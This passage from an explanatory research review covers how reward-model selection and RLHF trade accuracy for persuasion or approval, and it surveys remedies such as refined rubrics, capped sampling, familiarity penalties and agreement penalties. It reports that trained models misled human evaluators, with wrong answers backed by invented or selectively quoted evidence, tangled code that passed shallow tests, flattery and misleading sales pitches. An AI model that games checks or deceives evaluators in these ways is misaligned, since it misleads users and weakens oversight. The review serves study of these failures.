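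With the open-source models, selecting replies for persuasion lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. To measure accuracy, the researchers had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate 466,769 claims. It rated 81% of them as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers.

Even a small fall in that share can noticeably increase the number of false claims, because the selected replies contain more claims in total. Suppose, with invented figures, that a conversation normally has five claims, one of them false. After selection it would have 6.15 claims, about 1.4 of them false.

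Larger differences in accuracy came from instructions and training. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was asked to present facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other strategies. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. OpenAI had changed the training between the two versions, but outsiders can't tell which change had which effect.

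The researchers also estimated what someone could achieve by choosing among all these conditions at once. They used part of the data to predict which combinations of model, strategy and selection would persuade best, then checked the predictions on conversations not used to make them, which avoids the optimizer's curse. The predicted best conversations moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for an average one. They contained 22.5 claims instead of 5.6, and 30% of those claims were inaccurate instead of 16%, so a participant would have read about seven inaccurate claims instead of one. The gain is much larger than from choosing among replies by one model following one strategy, presumably because these candidates varied far more.

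### Whether the false claims did the persuading

Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the models' inaccuracy could be a by-product of persuasive writing rather than the reason it persuaded people, and they have some evidence for this. In one condition, they told Llama-3.1-405B, a large open-source model, to use made-up information. Its conversations were 0.73 points less persuasive than those with the ordinary instruction to present facts, a difference that could be due to chance.

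This was a weak test, because the instruction to fabricate lowered the share of accurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, probably too little to visibly affect opinions even if false claims were highly persuasive. Comparing all the conditions adds some support. When two conditions had the same total number of claims, the one with more inaccurate claims was never reliably more persuasive, and in two of the four sets of conversations it was reliably less persuasive. This may be partly because weaker models make more mistakes and also argue less well.

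Selection for persuasion can affect accuracy whether inaccuracy helps persuade people or is only a by-product. The reward model predicted changes of opinion and did not measure accuracy. If inaccurate claims persuade as well as accurate ones, selection favors neither, and the models' accuracy can drift. A developer could then prevent much of that drift by checking claims, with little loss of persuasiveness. If false claims persuaded better than true ones, checking claims would reduce persuasiveness more, and selection would keep favoring false claims.

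The reward model scored at least 12 replies at each turn. Fact-checking the ones that participants never saw could show whether the replies it chose were less accurate than the alternatives or just contained more claims. This comparison would hold the model, the participant and the conversation so far constant.

### Training that made errors harder to spot

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* used tasks with correct answers, which political persuasion rarely has, so the researchers could compare what people accepted with what was correct. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, with access to the story, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten computing students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could write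 and run their own tests.

The researchers trained the models by reinforcement learning and had people judge outputs from before and after. The reading task had two versions, with different reward models. One had learned from general votes in Chatbot Arena, the other from people's judgments of arguments about such stories. Correctness barely changed in any version, but people's judgments did:

| Task | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
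|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, specialized reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than tossing a coin. The programming students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so the evaluators had not become careless. In the reading task, the trained models backed wrong answers with invented or selectively quoted evidence and argued more consistently. In the programming task, the trained model's faulty programs more often passed every test the students wrote. They were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic.

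Training changed how easily people could detect errors here. Nobody chose the best of many candidates. Although the title refers to RLHF, the programming result does not come from human ratings. The researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model for programs, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest of its tests. This imitated the students, who typically wrote two or three simple tests. The two-test reward matched the students' verdicts about as well as the students matched one another, and better than the full set of tests did.

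The result is good evidence that training against a shallow check can produce work that fools people who rely on similar checks. It provides little evidence about small bonuses, because passing the two tests was the entire reward.

### The dispute over the reading task

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* later found serious faults in the reading experiments. Besides leaving the story text out of the reward model's input, as mentioned earlier, the training program cut the story so short for the language model that 86% to 88% of questions became unanswerable. The model chose answer B 88.5% of the time even before reinforcement learning, and in the paper's own runs of the original code, it ended up giving the same letter about 98% of the time. Training can still teach a model to sound right when it lacks the text it would need to learn to answer correctly.

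The critics then repeated the training with the general reward model, this time using a newer language model, giving both models the full story and letting the language model reason before answering. Correctness rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, correctness stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model failed to improve, but doesn't by itself explain why correctness fell in the original run.

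They did not repeat the study with people. A model that is right 72% of the time could still argue more convincingly when it is wrong, and only a test with new evaluators could show whether it does. But the original reading results are poor evidence about training in which the models have the information they need.

Another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original researchers. They point out that popular training software commonly truncates text, and that companies without much computing power face the same limit. They say they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who lack time to check a long document. This only partly defends the setup, since even a person with three minutes can look up a passage, which the reward model could not do.

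The programming experiment has held up better. About 30% of the problem descriptions exceeded the model's input limit, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But the critics write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if these faults explained most of the effect. No one has yet repeated the experiment with a corrected setup and new evaluators.

### Training on the choices of simulated customers

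El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, combined selection with training, using language models in place of a human audience. In their sales task, a small model wrote two pitches for a product from its Amazon description. GPT-4o-mini played 20 customers with different personalities, and each chose the pitch it preferred. The researchers trained the small model on the majority's choice, which amounts to a single round of rejection sampling with a pool of only two. They then compared its pitches for new products with the untrained model's. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments.

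The summary of the paper reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The full results, for the model Llama-3.1-8B, are less dramatic:

| Training | Wins against the untrained model | Pitches that misrepresent the product |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 2.28% |
| On preferred pitches | 56.3% | 2.41% |
| On preferred pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.60% |

The two headline figures come from different training methods. The 6.3% is how far the win rate exceeded an even split when simulated customers chose between two pitches, and no one bought anything. The 14.0% is a relative increase, from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more of the 1,024 pitches tested. GPT-4o graded the pitches. When it graded the same pitches from the untrained model three times, its figure ranged from 1.76% to 2.54%, so an increase of 0.32 percentage points could easily be chance.

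Other results vary widely. For a second model, Qwen3-8B, the share of social media posts with false information rose from 1.7% to 4.8% as its posts became more popular with simulated users. In the same task, Llama's posts also became more popular, but their share of false information fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. With a second set of simulated people, described by age, income and similar facts instead of personal histories, false information in election messages did not rise on average. The most consistent change was an increase in populist rhetoric in election messages, which occurred with both models and both audiences.

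The study includes one test with people. Participants were asked which of two product descriptions would make them more likely to buy, and in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%) they chose the one from the Llama model trained on preferences and comments. That corresponds to a bonus of about 0.25, well within the range found in preference records for features such as agreement. Having simulated customers choose the better of just two pitches, and training on the result, was enough to produce this advantage with real people.

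Misrepresentation can explain only a small part of the trained model's 6.2-percentage-point gain in win rate. The model misrepresented the product in 2.6% of its pitches. Even if all of those pitches had won, and half would have won anyway, misrepresentation would have added only 1.3 percentage points. Most of the gain must have come from wording, emphasis or legitimate content. El and Zou did not separate these, so some of the gain may reflect real improvements to the descriptions.

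## Trials of changes to the reward or to the selection rule

If strong selection goes wrong because of errors among the best-scoring answers, correcting those errors should help more than correcting others, and weaker selection should help wherever those errors are severe. Researchers have tried both remedies and have also tried removing the bonus for a single feature, so the results are evidence about the mechanism as well as the remedies.

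### Errors at the top and at the bottom of the ranking

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, worked out which errors in a reward do the most damage in KL-penalized training. Their theorem compares rewards that hand out the same set of scores but attach them to different answers. The scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so an answer's score u is also the fraction of the starting model's answers that score lower. Let q(u) be the answer's true rank on the same scale. The chance that the trained model's answer is better than a fresh one from the starting model is then

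win rate = ∫ q(u) × exp(βu) du / ∫ exp(βu) du

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The KL divergence depends only on the tilt strength β, so all these rewards move the model equally far, and any difference in win rate comes from q. At a tilt of 10, the top tenth of scores gets 63% of the weight and the bottom tenth gets less than 0.01%.

Zhang and colleagues compared a correct reward with rewards that reverse the order of the best or the worst answers. Their formula gives these win rates:

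| Reward | Tilt of 10 | Limit as the tilt grows |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90.0% | 100% |
| Worse half in reverse order | 89.8% | 100% |
| Best tenth in reverse order | 89.0% | 90% |
| Better half in reverse order | 59.5% | 50% |

The same mistake does about 150 times as much harm in the better half as in the worse half. Zhang and colleagues also found that a reward that ranks the best 10% correctly comes close to the optimum at a moderate KL divergence, however it scores the rest.

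They write that the win rate "collapses" when the reward is wrong at the top. That is true if the reward misranks a large part of the top. If only the best tenth is reversed, the win rate can't fall below 90%, because the answers that now come first were already in the best tenth. Like the earlier limit on lost quality, this shows that confusing answers of nearly equal quality does little harm.

The theorem also assumes that the score is a fixed function of true quality, so two equally good answers always get the same score. This excludes the case that matters most here, in which flattery raises an answer's score. The formula for the win rate still holds if q(u) is redefined as the average true rank of the answers at score u. It then closely resembles the rule for best-of-n, with exp(βu) in place of n × u^(n−1). A harmful feature does damage to the extent that it lowers q near u = 1.

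### Scoring criteria from pairs of excellent answers

To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues trained a model against rubrics and varied how well the rubrics could tell strong answers apart:

1. GPT-4.1 read a prompt and wrote a weighted list of yes-or-no criteria.
2. It then compared two answers from stronger models, worked out what separated them, and added or sharpened criteria accordingly.
3. In the versions with several rounds, each round compared the two answers that scored highest under the current criteria.
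4. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO, while GPT-4.1-mini checked which criteria each answer met.

The "good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the "great" ones from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The most varied version used 16 answers per prompt from a wider set of leading models. GPT-4.1 then compared the trained model's answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a version of the same model that its developer had already trained as an assistant. The table shows the share of comparisons the trained model won on two collections of general prompts, one of them from LMArena, and on medical and financial prompts.

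| Criteria refined on | General | LMArena | Medical | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No answers | 31.3% | 29.7% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| One good pair | 33.5% | 32.8% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| One great pair | 36.8% | 33.1% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Four great pairs | 38.7% | 34.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Four great, varied pairs | 39.7% | 35.1% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

Before training, the model's win rate was between 4% and 11%. Some of the differences between successive rows of the table are small enough to be chance, since a win rate measured on 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 1.5 points. But the order of the rows is the same in every column, and the gain from the first row to the last is between 5 and 13 points.

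In longer training runs on medical and financial prompts, the models trained on the initial criteria, or on criteria from a single pair, peaked early and then got worse. The models trained on criteria from several varied pairs also got worse, but much later.

To test whether accuracy at the top was responsible, the researchers checked how often the criteria picked the same answer as GPT-4.1. On pairs of strong answers, agreement rose from 40.3% with the initial criteria to 45.8% after one great pair and 49.2% after four. On pairs of weak answers, it started at 66.2% and rose by less than 3 points. These figures count ties as errors, so 40.3% is not worse than guessing. It probably means that many strong answers tied, in which case any small extra bonus would decide between them.

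The last row of the table fits the explanation less well. Using varied pairs slightly lowered agreement on strong answers, to 47.9%, yet the win rate rose in all four columns. Either something besides accuracy on strong answers contributed, or the measure of accuracy is too coarse to show a difference of this size.

GPT-4.1 both wrote the criteria and judged the results. Zhang and colleagues chose this setup, following the gold-model experiments, so that a mismatch in preferences between the criteria writer and the judge could not distort the comparison. As in those experiments, any preference the judge had, such as one for confident or thorough-looking answers, would count as quality.

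On HealthBench, an outside benchmark whose criteria come from medical experts, the score rose from 0.300 with the initial criteria to 0.351 with the most refined ones. The score on a similar finance benchmark rose from 0.269 to 0.302. But these are also rubric scores, and the earlier experiment with medical rubrics showed that such scores can rise while judges without the rubric come to prefer the untrained model.

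The content of the new criteria is more reassuring. In one medical case, two strong answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring the answer to call for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one did. Across the medical prompts, about 12% of the refinements moved a criterion from superficial to substantive qualities, and 0.5% concerned tone or communication. The method finds real differences between answers, so fewer near-ties are left for an incidental feature to decide.

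### Drawing fewer answers

A developer who can't improve the scores can still weaken the selection by choosing from fewer answers. Gui and colleagues tested a cap on n with the public data described earlier, in which each prompt has 32 answers marked right or wrong. They used half the prompts to check whether the four highest-scoring answers were correct less often than average. If so, they set n to the value that worked best on those prompts and measured the result on the other half. Otherwise, they left n at 32.

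Over all 65 pairings of a task with a reward model, the cap raised correctness by 0.85 percentage points compared with always choosing from 32 answers. Nearly all of that came from a 9.2-point gain in the six pairings, all on the Python task, where the top answers had been worse than average. In several of those six, the best cap was one answer, which means not using the reward model at all. Such a cap recovers the correctness lost through selection, but it doesn't provide the correct programs that a better reward model would have selected.

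The cap needs marked answers for the task. It also did no better, within the margin of error, than a softer rule that gives lower-ranked answers some chance of winning. The softer rule gained 0.68 points overall and the same 9.2 points as the cap on the six failures.

Yano and colleagues devised a stopping rule that doesn't need answers to be marked right or wrong. After at least 32 draws, it fits two bell curves to the scores so far and assumes that the curve with the higher average contains the correct answers. If the curve with the lower average is wider, wrong answers should eventually win, and the rule uses the earlier formula for unequal spreads to estimate when. Sampling stops once the number of draws reaches this estimate.

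The stopping rule recovered part of the accuracy lost on problems where best-of-n had gone wrong. With a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI, accuracy on these problems fell from 19.0% at n = 32 to 5.7% at n = 8,192. With the stopping rule and a maximum of 8,192 samples, accuracy was 11.6%. For three other reward models, the rule recovered roughly a third of the accuracy lost at large n. Accuracy over all problems hardly changed, but the rule reduced sampling by 21% to 32% at the largest n.

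One likely reason for the partial recovery is that the formula stops too late. In the earlier example with unequal spreads, it set the limit at 259 draws, although accuracy had peaked near 15. The assumption about the two curves can also fail. Wrong answers had the higher average score in 11% of the cases Yano and colleagues examined, but only 1.4% also had the narrower spread that would make the rule stop when it should continue.

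The assumption is more doubtful for flattery. On an open-ended prompt, the two curves might separate flattering answers from plain ones. The rule would then treat the flattering answers as correct and would stop early only to prevent plain ones from winning.

### More caution on some prompts than on others

Best-of-Tails, the method of Hsu and colleagues, adjusts how strongly it favors high-scoring answers for each prompt. It draws all n answers, scales their scores so that the maximum possible is 1, and uses the top √n scores to estimate how densely scores cluster near that maximum. It then picks an answer at random, with probabilities that depend on the scores and on this estimate. The selection weights are close to exponential in the score when few answers are near the maximum, and become nearly linear when many are.

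At a temperature of 0.1, a typical setting for the method, exponential weights make an answer scoring 1 about 148 times as likely to win as one scoring 0.5, while linear weights make it 1.8 times as likely.

Hsu and colleagues argue that when high scores are rare, steep weights are needed to pick out the few best answers and carry little extra risk. They argue that on a crowded prompt, with many high scores, steep weights push selection too far toward the extremes, where the reward model can badly overestimate quality. Extra caution on crowded prompts is also consistent with the best-of-n calculations, in which a small bonus had the largest effect in pools with a ceiling. Choosing almost at random among good candidates would keep a feature's share among winners close to its share in the pool.

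The researchers tested Best-of-Tails on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, using three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters and four reward models. They also tested it on open-ended instructions, with another reward model standing in for true quality. As n grew to 1,024, the true scores of ordinary best-of-n often rose and then fell, while those of a rule that always used linear weights leveled off early. Best-of-Tails scored higher than the linear rule and avoided the later decline. It needs no marked answers, but two settings must be tuned in advance, and its estimate of crowding is noisy with fewer than 50 draws.

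Gui and colleagues tested whether the spread of the top scores, with no information about correctness, could identify the cases where a cap on n would help. It did no better than chance, while the measure based on marked answers identified them almost perfectly. This gives some reason to doubt Best-of-Tails, which relies only on the shape of the scores, because that shape can't by itself show whether the highest scores belong to good answers. However, Gui and colleagues did not test the estimate that Best-of-Tails uses.

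### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, lower the scores of individual answers instead. They reason that a reward model is reliable on the kind of text it knows and unreliable on anything unusual. To measure how unusual an answer is, they train a small second network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers. The second network does this well on familiar text and badly on text unlike its training data, so its error serves as a warning. The score for selection becomes

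adjusted score = reward − λ × prediction error

with both parts put on a common scale. Training the second network requires prompts and the language model's own answers to them, but nobody has to mark the answers.

The researchers trained it on problems from GSM8K and then tested selection on new problems from that set and on two harder sets, MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, which contains reasoning tasks of many kinds. The answers came from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model. At n = 512, accuracy was:

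| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Familiarity only | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |
| Both | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |

On GSM8K the reward alone had peaked at 79.3% before falling, so the combination did better than the reward alone even at its best n. On the harder sets, ignoring the reward model altogether worked best, because its scores made the results worse and subtracting a penalty only partly corrected this.

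On one problem, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. On another, the penalty raised a short, correct solution from 976th to first. The wrong solution lacked the final line that the instructions required, and the correct one had it, so some of the improvement may come from favoring answers in the usual format. That is useful in a test with automatic marking but has little to do with judging the reasoning.

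This remedy addresses extremal Goodhart, in which the selected answers are unlike those the reward model learned from. But if the model opens half its answers with a compliment, a flattering answer is about as typical as a plain one. Both would then get about the same penalty, and a bonus of 0.20 would still decide near-ties.

### The case for leaving best-of-n alone

Sriraman and Block (2026) prove in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that ordinary best-of-n, with n chosen well, is already optimal up to a logarithmic factor if the aim is a high win rate against the starting model. This seems to count against all these alternatives. Block also worked on the familiarity penalty.

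Let ε be the share of pairs of ordinary answers that the reward model puts in the wrong order. Compared with any target policy, best-of-n loses at most a constant times

n × ε × ln(1/ε) + shortfall

The shortfall is the part of the target policy that best-of-n can't reach, because doing so would require making some answers much more probable than n draws allow. It shrinks as n grows, while the first term increases. The first term follows from the density formula for the winner, under which best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely as before. If the reward model misorders 1% of ordinary comparisons, drawing ten answers can raise that share to at most 10%.

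Sriraman and Block also prove that, in the worst case, no rule that uses only sampled answers and their scores can beat best-of-n by more than the logarithmic factor. Earlier theory found best-of-n inferior to more cautious rules, but it measured average quality and assumed that the reward model's scores were close to the true values. Sriraman and Block instead measure win rate, which depends only on how answers rank, and best-of-n likewise uses only the order of the scores.

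The remedies can still be useful despite this result. Most of the difficulty lies in choosing n, because the right value depends on ε and on the target, and Gui and colleagues needed marked answers to find it. The theorem assumes that a method doesn't use the reward model's internal representations, but the familiarity penalty does. Win rate is also a lenient measure of harm, because a loss for dangerous medical advice counts the same as a loss for a punctuation error.

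Since n can still be too large, Sriraman and Block propose a small change in which the system draws many answers and picks one at random from the top 1/M of them, for example from the best 100 of 1,000 when M is 10. Selection strength then depends on M, and drawing more answers no longer increases it.

In the earlier pool with uniform quality and a bonus of 0.05, this rule with M = 10 would pick an answer with the feature 62.5% of the time, however many candidates it drew. Ordinary best-of-n at n = 1,000 would do so more than 99.9% of the time. If the feature is harmless, switching to this rule lowers average quality from nearly 1 to about 0.95. If the feature lowers quality by 0.5 in a way the scores don't reflect, switching raises average quality from 0.50 to about 0.63. Whether to limit selection therefore depends on whether the feature does harm, which can't be determined from the scores.

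### Taking away the bonus for agreement

A developer who knows which feature causes the problem can try to remove its bonus. Shapira and colleagues look for the smallest change that stops training from increasing agreement with users' false beliefs. They consider all policies that agree no more often than the starting model and choose the one with the smallest KL divergence from the policy ordinary training would have produced. They prove that exactly one such policy exists and that training will produce it if the reward includes a suitable penalty for agreeing.

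For a single prompt, the size of the penalty follows from the earlier formula for a yes-or-no behavior. Agreement keeps its original share when m₁ equals m₀, the average exponential weights of agreeing and correcting answers. Subtracting c from the reward of every agreeing answer multiplies m₁ by exp(−βc), so the penalty must be

c = ln(m₁/m₀) / β

or zero if agreement would not have increased anyway. Every agreeing answer loses the same amount, so training still favors the better ones among them.

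If agreement earns a fixed bonus of 0.20 and is independent of quality, the required penalty is 0.20 at every tilt. Otherwise the penalty changes with the tilt, so a developer who optimizes harder would have to recalculate it. In the earlier example where a tenth of the agreeing answers gave dangerous advice, the required penalty is almost zero at a tilt of 0.1, 0.30 at a tilt of 1 and 0.39 at a tilt of 10.

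The method also requires identifying which prompts contain a false belief and which answers agree with it, and neither is easy to detect. In the study of preference records, for example, the AI graders often disagreed about which of two answers was more validating. If true beliefs were mislabeled as false, training would penalize the model for agreeing with users who are right.

Missed answers cause a different problem, because training makes them more common. Suppose half the starting model's answers agree with the user, the bonus is 0.20 and the tilt is 10, but the detector misses one agreeing answer in five, perhaps because these agree by implication. With a penalty of 0.20 on the agreeing answers it catches, agreement still rises from 50% to 69%, and undetected ones grow from 10% of all answers to 45%. Raising the penalty doesn't solve this, because even if it eliminated every agreeing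 answer that the detector caught, the undetected ones would make up 60% of the output.

A perfect detector would only keep agreement at its starting level, and the experiments on Claude 2 found that some flattery can already be present before reinforcement learning begins.

### When another feature takes over

*Reward Bias Substitution* objects more generally that penalizing one feature may only shift the advantage to another. In the main experiment, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against a larger reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 units of reward for every 100 tokens (word fragments) in an answer. They ran each setting four times.

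The penalty shortened the answers, as intended, but it also made the model express more confidence and become less accurate on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions that it had to answer in its own words. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training.

The reason the length penalty had this effect is less certain. The researchers' explanation is that once longer answers no longer raised the reward, optimization increased confidence instead. Short answers may also leave less room for reasoning and caveats. The penalty was also severe. In the mathematics pools that Yano and colleagues scored with the same reward model, scores had a standard deviation of roughly 5 to 9 units, so at the higher setting 100 extra tokens could lower a score by as much as one standard deviation. A penalty matched to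 a bonus of 0.20 might have done much less damage. Comparing the trained model's answers with equally short ones from the original model would help separate the two explanations.

Simple arithmetic supports the idea that, among nearly equal answers, removing one bonus lets another decide the winner. Suppose a third of the candidates flatter the user, a third sound especially confident and a third are plain, and all are equally good. Flattery adds 0.20 to an answer's score, confidence adds 0.10 and plainness adds nothing. In a pool of ten, a flattering answer wins 98% of the time and a confident one just under 2%. If the developer removes the bonus for flattery, a confident answer wins 98% of the time. Plain answers gain almost nothing, because the bonus for confidence is now the largest.

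The harm depends on which feature comes next. Replacing compliments with headings would do users little harm, but unjustified certainty could leave them worse off than the compliments did.

Substitution is weaker when quality varies widely or when features occur independently. In the ideal policy at a fixed tilt, the odds of each independent feature depend only on its own bonus, so removing one bonus leaves the others' odds unchanged. Training that divides by the spread of scores can change those odds, because removing one source of variation increases the influence of the rest.

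*Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no score computed on a fixed set of answers, as in an ordinary evaluation, can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or overcorrects, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer. A corrected reward may show no preference for length on that set, but the model trained on it will write different answers, in which length, confidence and quality may be related differently.

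The researchers surveyed 30 published attempts to remove a bias and found that none reported enough to rule out such a shift, though the corrections may still have worked. They recommend applying the corrected reward to at least two models, by best-of-n or by training, and then measuring length, confidence, flattery and correctness in the new answers. Tracking only the feature that the penalty targets would not reveal a shift, because that feature will decline either way.
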